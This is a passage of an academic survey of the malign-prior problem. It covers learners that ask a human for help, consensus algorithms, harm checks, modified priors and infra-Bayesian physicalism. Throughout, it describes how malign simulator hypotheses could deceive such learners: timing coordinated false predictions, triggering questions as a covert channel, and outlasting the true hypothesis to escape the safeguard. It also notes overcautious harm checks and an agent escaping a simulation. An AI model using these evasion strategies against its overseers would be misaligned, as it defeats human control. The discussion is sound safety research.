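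The learner did much better here than the theorems guarantee. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, Theorem 2 gives the true one less than a one in 100 million chance of ever leaving the plausible set. But there are 17 possible actions, counting the option to do nothing, so $C$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, and even a learner that asks at all 32,768 steps satisfies Theorem 1. For a run of this length, the limit in Theorem 5 falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the agent is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. The theorems establish that such a learner can exist, but they don't explain why this one asked fewer than 500 questions. The example also has no malign hypotheses, only wrong ones that ordinary data eliminated quickly.

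Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $\delta$, $C$ grows at least as the fourth power of $1/\delta$. They suggest starting with a long run of questions and treating the weights at the end as the new prior. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. Starting this way works badly if each false hypothesis errs at a different step.

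### How many questions attackers can force

Christiano used that worst case to object to Cohen's announcement. Suppose there are $N$ hypotheses with equal weight, one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the false hypotheses imply that the same catastrophic action is right. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest give the same answer as the true one. The learner can't tell in advance which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask for help every time. The number of questions grows as $1/\delta$. Christiano thought $\delta$ for a complete model of a human might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

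Cohen agreed that the number could not be better than this in the worst case, and that the limit he had proved was worse. But he thought the worst case was an unrealistic picture of how learning begins. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the true one will probably have predicted something else. The number of questions needed to get through this stage grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. The remaining hypotheses could predict correctly and err on purpose, so the length of the second stage depends on their weight relative to that of the true hypothesis.

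Kosoy turned this reasoning into a simple algorithm with an easily derived limit. It covers hypotheses that make definite yes-or-no predictions. The designers know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that the malign ones have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$. They start by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each step, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1, respectively.

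- If $p_0>p_1+\varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, answer 0.
- If $p_1>p_0+\varepsilon$, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, answer 1.
- Otherwise, ask the human.

The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the answers safe because if 0 leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead if every malign hypothesis were removed. If all the surviving hypotheses agree, the true one agrees too.

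The learner asks only when the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so each answer eliminates nearly half of the remaining weight. If the total was $W$, it is now at most $(W+\varepsilon)/2$. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions, the remaining weight is comparable to $\varepsilon$, and the halving can stop. Each further question still eliminates at least one hypothesis, because the two sides disagree and one of them is wrong. Every hypothesis weighs at least $\delta$, so about $\varepsilon/\delta$ of them can be left. The total number of questions is therefore about

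$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac\varepsilon\delta$$

If $\varepsilon=2^{-20}$ and $\delta=2^{-30}$, about 20 questions eliminate most of the prior and up to 1,024 more deal with the remaining hypotheses, for a total of up to about 1,044. By comparison, with the same $\delta$, two actions and $\alpha=2^{-40}$, the constant in Theorem 1 is about $7\times10^{46}$. Nearly all of Kosoy's 1,044 questions come from the advantage ratio, $\varepsilon/\delta$. Christiano thought this ratio might well be $2^{100}$ or more, which would allow about $10^{30}$ questions.

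Kosoy listed two further assumptions. The first is that any predictor using only non-malign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy had pointed out a gap in a similar assumption, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each came from a different harmless hypothesis. The second is that asking for help never makes a safe situation unsafe. Kosoy said people could and should question this second assumption.

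Christiano accepted that the algorithm solves the problem for predictable humans. For unpredictable ones, where an attack can consist of small shifts in probability, he expected the number of questions to grow as $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, which is about a million in the example. The square is plausible because detecting that a probability is off by a fraction $x$ usually takes about $1/x^2$ observations. Kosoy thought the extension was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because a series of probabilities can go to zero and still have an infinite sum.

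### Whether attackers would take turns

The count of $\varepsilon/\delta$ assumes that the malign hypotheses err one at a time. Cohen doubted that they would, because some moments are much better for an attack than others. Many simulators would choose the same moments, and a single answer would then eliminate all of their hypotheses. Spreading out the attacks would wear out the human, but no simulator has a reason to give up a good moment for a benefit that all of them share.

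Christiano replied that competent simulators would avoid attacking when the learner is almost certain to ask a question. Suppose the human will answer only a billion questions, and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses. Among the two billion best opportunities to attack, at least one must have a chance of a question of at most one half. Simulators who attacked then could expect to do at least half the damage possible at the two-billionth-best opportunity. Cohen answered that the learner asks whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, rather than at moments chosen in advance, so every attack triggers a question while the true hypothesis remains plausible. The simulators can only hope that the operators will eventually lose patience and raise $\alpha$.

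Cohen describes the algorithm correctly, and Christiano's argument applies to an operator with a limited budget. The guarantee holds only while someone is willing to answer the algorithm's requests for help.

Hubinger also suggested that the malign hypotheses could imitate the true one until it drops out of the plausible set, then all make false predictions at once. Cohen answered that imitation can't push the true hypothesis out, because it leaves the advantage ratio unchanged. The attack never becomes possible if $\alpha$ is low enough, though it becomes possible almost immediately if $\alpha$ is too high.

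### The cost of keeping many hypotheses

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski discusses what he calls the consensus algorithm, which keeps a set of hypotheses and answers only when they agree. Demski had heard many people discuss it less optimistically than Cohen did, and he gave several reasons for doubt. Cohen replied to each in the comments.

Demski's mildest objection is that a consensus takes too much computation. If the hypotheses are neural networks, a consensus of 100 takes 100 times as much computation as a single network. The number needed depends on how often training produces a safe one. If each network has a 10% chance of being safe, 44 independent networks would include at least one safe network with a probability of 99%. If the chance is 0.01%, it would take about 46,000. But whether one network is safe is probably not independent of whether the others are.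 An unsafe training method may produce unsafe networks nearly every time, in which case training more of them doesn't help.

Cohen replied that any method that finds one good hypothesis has already considered many others, so the learner only has to keep the runners-up. Demski answered that gradient descent has no real runners-up to keep, because the earlier versions of a network are mostly worse copies of the final one. Cohen thought that a generally intelligent learner would have to generate diverse hypotheses somewhere, and that extracting them from a network was a clear problem people could work on. Demski agreed that publishing the theory first was reasonable, but reported that people he knew had thought hard about the consensus algorithm for a long time and concluded that it was not a productive approach.

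A commenter, SoerenMind, proposed an arrangement that needs less compute in the same discussion. Designers would train once in a way that approximates the full set of weights, then draw perhaps 100 hypotheses from the result. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggested that ordinary training may already make such draws in small networks. These draws are a poor defense if the attackers have a large advantage. With an advantage ratio of 1,000, about 90% of samples of 100 would contain no honest hypothesis.

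Kosoy and Hubinger argued about the same problem under Cohen's announcement. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks and checking how well they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and cited evidence that the differences shrink as networks get larger. Kosoy also argued that an algorithm that produces a malign prediction on purpose must somewhere contain the information that the prediction is false and that an honest alternative fits the data. A learner that could produce such an algorithm should also be able to produce one that uses this information to abstain. Hubinger objected that a simple goal can lead a network to work out a complicated deception while it is running, without the deception being stored anywhere that training could reuse. Kosoy's argument shows that an abstaining predictor is possible in principle, but not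 that training would find it as easily as a deceptive one.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

Demski's next objection concerns the realizability assumption. Cohen had argued that imitation makes this assumption more reasonable, because the imitator can be larger than the person it imitates and doesn't have to model the whole world, including itself. Demski replied that it would take, conservatively, $10^{100}$ hypotheses to include an exact copy of his brain. Cohen agreed that nobody could compute them all, and said he had meant that the assumption was realistic in theory.

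If no hypothesis is exactly right, a benign one can be eliminated by bad luck. Demski imagines learning to imitate Sally, who has many small quirks that nobody could infer from one another. After a while, the 100 best hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each includes a lucky guess about a different quirk. A benign hypothesis called Ted is right about Sally and flowers, and a malign one called Jerry is right about Sally and butter. When butter unexpectedly becomes very important to Sally, Ted makes a series of bad predictions and drops out of the top 100. If all the remaining hypotheses are malign, they can all make the same false prediction, and the learner will see no disagreement.

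Cohen replied that limited knowledge should affect malign and benign hypotheses alike. There should also be a benign hypothesis that is right about butter and a malign one that is right about flowers, so the outcome still depends on the relative weights of the two groups. He added that an intelligent learner could combine what Ted and Jerry got right into a new hypothesis. This answers the example if the learner considers every reasonable hypothesis. Cohen conceded that a method generating only a few hypotheses might miss the benign version of one it needs.

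The mathematics supports Demski's worry about long runs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the truth lies exactly between two hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. Each hypothesis will then hold nearly all the weight infinitely often. After 10,000 tosses, heads could easily lead tails by 100, which would put the heads hypothesis about 58 bits ahead. The travel agency's $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ tolerates a gap of about 46 bits, so it would already have excluded the tails hypothesis. If the excluded hypothesis were the benign one, the learner would have lost its protection by chance. Cohen accepted that such swings can go on forever but suggested that, for a finite lifetime, designers could choose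 $\alpha$ low enough to cover them. A lower $\alpha$ lets more hypotheses count as plausible, so the learner asks more questions.

### Who decides when to ask

The objection that Demski considers decisive is that a malign hypothesis can make the learner ask for help at any moment by disagreeing with the other hypotheses, even though it can't control the answer. A self-driving car might ask for guidance in the middle of an emergency maneuver. The request itself also affects the world, and a clever enough attacker might find a moment when it sets off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe.

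Cohen answered the car example by saying that the learner imitates what the human would do when called. If a person taking over suddenly would crash, the honest hypotheses also predict a crash, and the learner would crash without asking. The problem is the choice of what to imitate. He suggested warning the human a few steps ahead, so that they can start driving in a simulator before their choices count. A small team could do this for many cars at once, although false alarms would mean more questions.

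Cohen argued that a malign hypothesis can send a signal through the timing of a question only once, because its wrong prediction then eliminates it. A question at step 469,712 conveys at most about 20 bits, and he couldn't see how anyone would cause a disaster with that. Several hypotheses could coordinate on a longer message, but any other malign hypothesis could spoil it with a badly timed question. Designers could also add random questions, perhaps once in a million steps. Demski thought a sufficiently intelligent attacker could exploit any output channel. Cohen replied that this is a sensible attitude for choosing what to research, but that it means treating a 20-bit channel as if it were unlimited.

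Cohen makes a good point about the size of the channel, but "once" applies only to hypotheses that make definite predictions. In his learner, predictions are probabilities, and a hypothesis can survive several errors. Suppose a malign hypothesis starts level with the true one and gives a probability of 10% to an action that the true one gives 90%. If the demonstrator takes the action, the malign hypothesis loses about 3.2 bits relative to the true one. With an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, it could do this about 14 times before it dropped out. A hypothesis that shifted the probabilities less could prompt questions for longer, but less reliably. The channel is still narrow compared with control over the learner's actions, and Cohen seems right that closing off everything else would be real progress.

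Demski also objects that the questions never stop completely. Even a short program can behave perfectly for a huge number of steps and then change. If the learner considers all programs up to a certain length, the time by which it is sure to have found the right one grows faster than any computable function of that length. Designers therefore can't keep the learner in a safe place until it has finished learning, and somebody must always be on call. Cohen accepted this but considered it a minor drawback, because the questions become rare and one person can serve many copies of the system.

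Christiano worried that if AI systems run much of the economy and share the same plausible hypotheses, one disagreement among those hypotheses could halt all the systems at once, and waiting might itself be dangerous. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project, whose pauses would do little harm, to research how to organize such a world.

### The margin for disagreement

Kosoy later described a dilemma for learners of this type in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Someone had suggested an AI system that pauses for a human whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy compared this to using confidence thresholds, which set how far one answer must lead before the learner acts without asking. If the system pauses for every tiny conflict, it will always be paused. If the designers allow some margin, the malign hypotheses will win, because for a Cartesian learner they explain a great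 deal that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained.

Suppose the malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. A learner that ignores any hypothesis with less than a millionth of the weight will ignore the true one and act on the malign ones. To avoid this, it must consider hypotheses with only a trillionth of the weight, and a great many may have at least that much. Kosoy's algorithm would be safe here, since its margin is as large as the total malign weight. But it might have to ask about a trillion questions, which would take about 35,000 years at one per second.

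The dilemma does not apply when the ratio is small. With a ratio of 1,000, a learner can consider every hypothesis that might be true and still finish asking most of its questions in a reasonable time. But a rule for asking for help can't reduce the ratio, so Kosoy also looked for a better prior.

### Cautious estimates of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same set of plausible hypotheses to check an AI agent's actions rather than to imitate someone. Their system rejects any proposed action whose risk of harm is too high. They compare the system to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the correct member is in the minority, the average of the members' risk estimates may be far too low, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

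Let $\eta$ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If $\alpha<\eta\delta$, then with a probability of at least $1-\eta$, the following holds at every step and for every proposed action:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true hypothesis})\le\max_{\pi\ \text{plausible}}P(\text{harm}\mid\pi)$$

A simpler version of the bound multiplies every hypothesis's estimate of harm by its current weight and divides the largest product by $\eta\delta$. The result can easily exceed 1, which makes it useless as an upper bound on a probability. The bound that uses the plausible set avoids this problem, but the set is much harder to approximate than the weights.

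This system uses the highest probability of harm, whereas the imitator uses the lowest probability of acting. In both systems, a malign hypothesis can't make a dangerous action look safe while the true hypothesis remains plausible. It can still make safe actions look dangerous, but the imitator handles this better because when it asks for help, the answer counts against whichever hypothesis was wrong. When the harm check rejects an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmful, so a false warning can persist indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and note that some simple theories might keep classifying harmless actions as harmful however much data the system collects.

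A test of the approach used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payoff of each arm depends on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. The machine explodes if a payoff exceeds the highest average payoff of any arm, so the most profitable arm explodes half the time. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

With $\alpha$ close to 1, the check rarely rejected anything, and the agent usually died early. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned very little. At intermediate values, the check performed about as well as one that used the weighted average of the hypotheses. To guarantee a failure rate of 1% with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-5}$, which is in the overcautious range.

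The experiment included no malign hypotheses, so it measured the downside of caution but did not test whether caution protects against them. A weighted average is a sensible guide when the only problem is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. If simulators held nearly all the weight, the average would be close to their estimate, and only a check that also considered hypotheses with very little weight could detect the danger.

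## Changing the prior or what hypotheses describe

A learner that asks for help may need a number of questions roughly equal to the advantage ratio, so it is practical only if that ratio is small. Much of the simulators' advantage comes from skipping part of the bridge rule. Kosoy therefore looked for a prior under which skipping it would give them no advantage, and later for hypotheses that need no bridge rule.

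### A random automaton as the bridge

Kosoy sketched the new prior in the discussion of Cohen's imitation learner, after agreeing with Christiano that a simulation hypothesis could shorten the bridge rules a great deal. The laws of physics probably have a short description, but applying them to a whole universe can take an enormous amount of computation. A bridge rule may be the opposite, a long list of arbitrary details that is easy to apply. Kosoy's prior therefore selects the physics for simplicity and the bridge for ease of computation:

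1. Draw a program $h$ from the Solomonoff prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number $n$ with a probability proportional to $n^{-1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number.
3. Draw a finite automaton with $n$ states, filling in its table at random.
4. Feed the output of $h$ into the automaton, and treat what comes out as the learner's observations.

A finite automaton is a very simple computer whose only memory is its current state. Its table gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming symbol. A small $\alpha$ makes large automata likely. When $\alpha$ is 0.01, the automaton has more than a billion states about 80% of the time. Kosoy argued that every hypothesis would then have room for a complex bridge rule, whether it needed one or not, so needing only a simple one would no longer give simulators an advantage.

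Christiano had once considered something similar but found a problem with giant universes. A short program can run every possible program in turn. If the prior did not penalize complicated bridges, a bridge could pick out the output of any one of those programs, however long, and the prior would no longer favor simple hypotheses.

Kosoy replied that complexity in the bridge isn't free, because the table is random. Picking out a program of $n$ bits takes a particular automaton with a number of states at least proportional to $n$. Say that it takes $n$ states, and that the automaton actually drawn has a much larger number, $m$. The chance that the large automaton contains the required one is about

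$$\frac{m!}{(m-n)!}\,m^{-2n}\approx m^{-n}$$

The fraction counts the ways of matching the $n$ required states to states of the large automaton. Each required state has two transitions, one for reading a 0 and one for a 1, and each of these $2n$ transitions leads to the right state with probability $1/m$. If $m$ is a million and $n$ is 100, the result is about $2^{-2000}$. A 100-bit program drawn directly as the physics has weight $2^{-100}$, so leaving the choice to the bridge makes a hypothesis far less likely.

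This answers Christiano's objection, but it also seems to undermine the proposal. If the true hypothesis needs a bridge with 50 particular states, the same formula gives it a penalty of about 1,000 bits. Simulators can send their data in a form that needs only copying, which takes an automaton with one or two states and has a penalty of 20 to 40 bits. A complicated bridge gets a small penalty only if a great many different automata would work equally well, and Kosoy's sketch doesn't show that they would.

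There is also a limit to how much such a change can help. Kosoy acknowledged that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but pointed out that the simulators' advantage is also a constant factor. The size of the constant therefore matters. The old prior already contains programs that simulate our physics and pass the output through a random automaton. If the instructions for doing this take 200 bits, the change can raise the weight of the honest hypotheses by at most 200 bits, and possibly by much less.

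Kosoy hoped to prove that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, two agents who use this prior in the same universe and have roughly the same information will reach similar beliefs. An AI and its user would then agree about whether they were in a simulation. Kosoy expressed the same hope in later work, which uses a different kind of hypothesis.

### A language that simulators can't predict

Christiano found the whole approach frightening because bridge rules are only one way a prior that people write down will predictably be bad. Such a prior will also lack the anthropic update, and its programming language may be a poor choice. He thought an attacker could exploit any flaw the designers missed.

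Kosoy expected most flaws to be harmless. A bias in the prior favors simulators whose own universe fits the bias. Because they evolved there, they will tend to share the bias and look for targets in universes that also fit it, which makes them worse at imitating ours. The bias would then lower $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ by similar amounts. This argument is plausible for simulators who don't notice the bias, but less convincing for the ones Christiano describes, who study which priors would favor them and choose their targets accordingly.

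Designers could try to make that study useless by choosing the programming language at random, based on historical data that nobody elsewhere could predict, such as a year of lottery results. Simulators then wouldn't know which version of the prior they faced. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* notes that if the way people use the prior depends on precise historical data, simulators need a very precise simulation to influence it, which takes more computing power. Xu guessed that simulators gain 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on learners with a suitable language. Without that gain, the ten-bit lead that follows from Christiano's guess becomes a deficit of 10 to 20 bits.

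But simulators can simulate the learner's world with many different lottery results and interfere only where the resulting language suits them, so they don't have to predict the lottery. Each set of results has a tiny chance of being the real one, which lowers the weight of the simulators' hypothesis, but the true hypothesis can't predict the numbers either and loses at least as much weight. Randomizing would therefore work mainly against simulators who can't run that many simulations.

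The languages would also have to differ a lot. Kosoy expects any two universal machines that are "not too crazy" to give similar priors, in which case switching between them would hardly affect the simulators. Stranger languages might affect them more, but could also lengthen the description of our own physics.

### Excluding simulations

A more direct approach is what Kosoy calls an atheist prior, which excludes simulation hypotheses. A commenter on the malign-prior argument similarly suggested that an AI could behave as if it were outside any simulation. Simulators can corrupt only the AIs they simulate, so the real AI would be safe as long as it ignored them. Another participant replied that it is unclear how to specify which hypotheses to filter out, and the commenter agreed that this was the difficulty.

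The filter would need a formal definition of a simulation, and the programs in a Solomonoff prior aren't labeled as simulations. By a standard theorem of computer science, no procedure can determine for every program whether its output has a property like this one, so designers would have to settle for a rough criterion. A criterion that covered only computers running a copy of the learner's world would miss the zoo Earths described earlier, which are physical planets with hidden machinery. A broader one might exclude the truth, since engineers do test AI systems in simulated environments, and a system in such a test would be unable to believe that it was in a simulation.

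### Keeping up with the attackers

Christiano preferred an approach that doesn't require designers to foresee every flaw. He wanted the learner to be epistemically competitive with any attacker inside its hypotheses, which means that the learner notices whatever the attacker has noticed. For example, a competitive learner would also make the anthropic update, caring more about its decision if it were one that simulators single out as important.

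In the earlier accounting, this would give the true hypothesis the same saving $s$ as the simulators. With the invented figures used there, the simulators were 30 bits ahead. If the true hypothesis also saves 100 bits, the simulators are 70 bits behind.

Cohen's direct program for the anthropic update would achieve this for one insight, but Christiano wanted it for all insights, including logical facts that a civilization might learn as it evolves. Christiano thought that a learner less perceptive than the agents in its hypotheses would be in trouble for other reasons. He didn't describe an algorithm that would achieve his goal, and Kosoy replied by asking for a link to an explanation.

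Kosoy had a related idea about how a learner searches for hypotheses. A malign hypothesis has to represent the true one to imitate it. If finding a hypothesis always meant also finding any others represented within it, a learner that found the malign hypothesis would also have the true one. Kosoy didn't know how to prove that a search could have this property but thought it plausible. Christiano was doubtful because the simulators have an easier task. They can reason about a short list of candidates, while the learner needs a distribution broad enough to include them all.

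### Hypotheses without a point of view

Kosoy's more radical proposal is to stop describing the world from the learner's point of view. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) argue that Cartesian learners misapply the preference for simplicity. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple. A Cartesian learner can't use such a theory as a hypothesis until it adds a bridge rule linking the theory to its observations, and that rule is probably longer than the laws themselves.

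Solomonoff induction can learn a 1,000-bit bridge rule with at most 1,000 bits of extra loss. Kosoy and Appel argue that even 500 extra bits matter when a malign hypothesis is competing with the true one, because they change the relative weight of the two by a factor of $2^{500}$. The resulting false predictions may be rare but important.

In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave an example of how a Cartesian learner goes wrong. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel turns black. The AI considers the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of nature would have to include a special case for one particular camera. But for a Cartesian learner, the hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics,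 because "all pixels black" is a very short description of its input. Simulators exploit the same fault, since their hypothesis also gives a special role to what the learner sees.

A physicalist learner's hypotheses describe the universe without mentioning the learner. The learner knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. The inputs the code receives there are what the learner should expect to observe if it lives in that universe. The same search works for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis has to describe where the learner is.

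This requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the clearest account. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. Most of these assignments contain errors, such as giving 42 as the output of a program that computes $7\times9$. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical histories. A hypothesis is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, so it covers both what programs output and what happens in the world.

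A procedure called the bridge transform then adds to each history the set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ of assignments consistent with that history. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the history contains that computation. Suppose a lamp is on if a certain program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. A history in which the lamp is on is consistent only with the output 1, so that universe runs the program. If the lamp would be on either way, and nothing else depends on the program, both outputs are consistent with the history and the universe needn't be running it.

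Ordinary probabilities don't work here because a Bayesian learner gives definite probabilities to the outputs of programs, and the bridge transform then treats more or less every program as running everywhere. Kosoy and Appel instead use infra-Bayesianism, their earlier theory of learners whose hypotheses don't include the exact truth. It represents a belief as an unweighted set of probability distributions. The learner chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

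Physicalism removes the advantage that simulators get from bridge rules, because the true hypothesis no longer contains a bridge rule for them to shorten. It also has the learner take for granted that it is a predictor, as Eisenstat says it should. But the learner might still take a universe with simulators seriously if that universe had a shorter description than ours and ran the learner's code on the same inputs.

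Kosoy thinks that any advantage the simulation hypothesis still has would be good evidence for it. To make our laws much shorter, the hypothesis would have to explain something about them, such as the values of some physical constants, and that would be a strange coincidence unless we were in a simulation. Christiano objected that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer may reason about which aspects of reality matter for prediction and attend to those, but that doesn't mean reality works that way. His objection applies to any learner that has to approximate, and physicalism doesn't answer it.

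The original theory also implied what Kosoy and Appel called the monotonicity principle, which says that a physicalist agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. For such an agent, the destruction of the universe would always be the worst possible outcome, and creating another, disconnected world could never make things worse. This is awkward because most people can imagine outcomes worse than destruction. The problem came from the bridge transform, which always allowed for the possibility that every computation was running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by starting from the possibilities in which a history settles as few computations as it can.

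### Self-prediction is not enough

A learner can treat itself as part of the world and still have Cartesian hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive. Each hypothesis is a universe that includes the agent, and simpler universes get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The purpose is to explain cooperation. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so decide to cooperate.

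This has little bearing on the bridge-rule problem. The agents still judge a universe by how well it predicts their own stream of actions and perceptions, so a hypothesis must still pick out that stream, and simulators could have a shorter way to do so. The theory also shows that predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. Solomonoff induction has a similar guarantee, which doesn't prevent a rare false prediction at an important moment.

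The paper may be more relevant to the simulators' motives, which depend on whether they expect the learner's conclusions to match their choices. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that treat their own decisions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Civilizations that reasoned this way might find Christiano's attack more sensible than Cohen did.

### An AI that has to find its user

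Kosoy wants to use physicalism to build an AI that learns what a person values and acts on those values. Simulators could then also target the AI's beliefs about that person. One commenter on the malign-prior argument imagined a simulator called Mu, who convinces an AI that what looks like a human is really a "muman", a creature that pretends to be human but has Mu's values. An AI that learned its goals by watching this creature would end up working for Mu.

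Kosoy's first proposal, from 2022, is PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It later became physicalist superimitation, which Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes. In each hypothesis about the universe, the AI finds all the agents, works out which one is its user, and infers what that user wants. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one. Then it chooses the course of action with the best expected result, judging the result under each hypothesis by the goals of the user in that hypothesis. If most of the weight is on hypotheses in which the user is a muman, the AI will mostly serve Mu.

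To find the agents, PreDCA gives each program a score for how well it pursues some simple goal. If $U$ is a possible goal and $K(U)$ is the length of its shortest description, the score of a program $G$ is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{a random policy does at least as well as } G \text{ by } U)-K(U)$$

If only one random policy in a million does as well as the program, and the goal takes 12 bits to describe, the score is about 8. The score subtracts the goal's description length because every object is perfect at the goal of behaving exactly as it does. That goal takes a long description, so achieving it doesn't make an object such as a table count as an agent.

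PreDCA looks for the user among the AI's precursors, the agents who could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Simulators pass this test, because in their universe the AI exists only if they run it. Kosoy therefore added criteria meant to exclude remote aliens and simulators. The 2023 version relies on the user having a shorter causal loop with the AI than any other agent has. The AI starts up in a room with its user, who reads everything it displays while a camera shows it what the user does, so each responds quickly to the other.

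Someone asked Kosoy whether simulators could alter their simulated world so that they were in the loop and the user wasn't. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match everything the AI sees, or the AI will reject it. It must therefore compute the AI and the user responding to each other, in a loop as tight as the real one. The questioner suggested that the simulators could slow the user's responses slightly by making small changes in places the AI knows little about, such as parts of the user's brain. Kosoy replied that a slightly slower user would still be close enough to qualify. If the simulators also joined the loop, there would be two candidates, and under the 2023 rules the AI would discard the hypothesis.

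A second safeguard is that the AI considers only what the user was like before the AI began to affect them, so it has no reason to change the user's values. The AI must then reconstruct the past from present observations. A commenter worried that someone could destroy or fake evidence, and another answered that tampering leaves physical traces that a capable AI would find. The first commenter asked whether there would always be enough traces, and nobody estimated how much evidence could be lost. One reply was that anyone with a large digital footprint leaves enough information to reconstruct their preferences. Another was that an AI capable enough to be dangerous should be able to reconstruct the past fairly accurately, though its writer thought it worth asking what would happen if physics made this impossible.

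### Whether the AI and its user would agree

The AI might identify the right person and still be wrong about the world. Kosoy's defense is a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Cartesian agents don't have this property. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Simulators have more reason to simulate Alice's point of view, so a Cartesian Alice will be much more inclined than Bob to believe that she is in a simulation. But if Alice observes Bob closely, her simulators have to simulate him too. A physicalist Bob looks for places where his program is running and finds one in Alice's simulation, so he gives that simulation about as much credence as she does.

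If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the argument depends on how much detail the simulators include. If they leave the user out, the AI and the user could rightly disagree, like Matolcsi's oracle and farmer. Kosoy recognizes a similar gap, in which simulators might run a copy of the user that is convincing on camera but too rough for the AI's procedure for finding agents to recognize as an agent. The user wouldn't identify with such a copy either.

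Kosoy suggests that the AI could accept rough copies as possible users, or that any copy good enough to fool the AI might have to be an agent with similar goals. Neither suggestion has a proof. Accepting rough copies would also make mistakes more likely in the real world. Kosoy already warns that the test for agents must be strict enough that the user is the only thing in the room that passes it.

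The conjecture also requires the user to reason roughly as a physicalist agent does, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether humans do. Even if the conjecture holds, the AI's beliefs would only be sure to agree with the user's, and both could be wrong. Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it does what is best for the user's goals according to the user's own beliefs. If the evidence would lead both of them to believe in simulators, the AI could do what the simulators reward and still be aligned in this sense, which would not reassure people who think that belief is a mistake.

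Commenters also pointed out that PreDCA specifies what the AI should calculate but not how, and no computer could check every hypothesis and every course of action. A practical AI would have to use shortcuts to search, and the search could produce internal reasoners with their own aims, as might happen in a neural network. One commenter complained that PreDCA seemed to solve this by assuming that somebody will have found a learning theory with provable guarantees. Kosoy treats such a theory as work still to be done, and describes the 2023 proposal as an informal model.

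Even a sound way of weighing hypotheses would leave some dangers. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an AI that assumes running a program never has side effects. Such an AI might simulate a malign agent to find out what the agent would do, and the agent might escape from the simulation.

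## Two disputes that divide the positions: relative weight and rare errors

Much of the disagreement about defenses concerns two questions. The first is how large the advantage ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ is, which determines whether asking for help is practical. The second is whether a limit on the learner's total error makes the learner safe, given that the simulators may need only one false prediction at the right moment.

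### How far ahead the malign hypotheses could be

In the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of at least $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$). He believed Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, took the same view.

Christiano pointed out that realistic models may be very long. If the true hypothesis takes a trillion bits, a malign rival 100 bits shorter differs from it in length by one part in ten billion. He would be surprised if the two lengths were that close, unless a model stores its skills almost entirely separately from its values. This comparison may mislead, because most of those trillion bits would presumably be facts about the world that both hypotheses need. If both store these facts in the same way, only the remaining parts can differ in length.

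Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis is shorter than the malign one. A malign hypothesis has to compute the truth and then determine when and how to output something false. Cohen reasoned that the part that computes the truth must be simpler than the whole, and that this part is a true hypothesis on its own.

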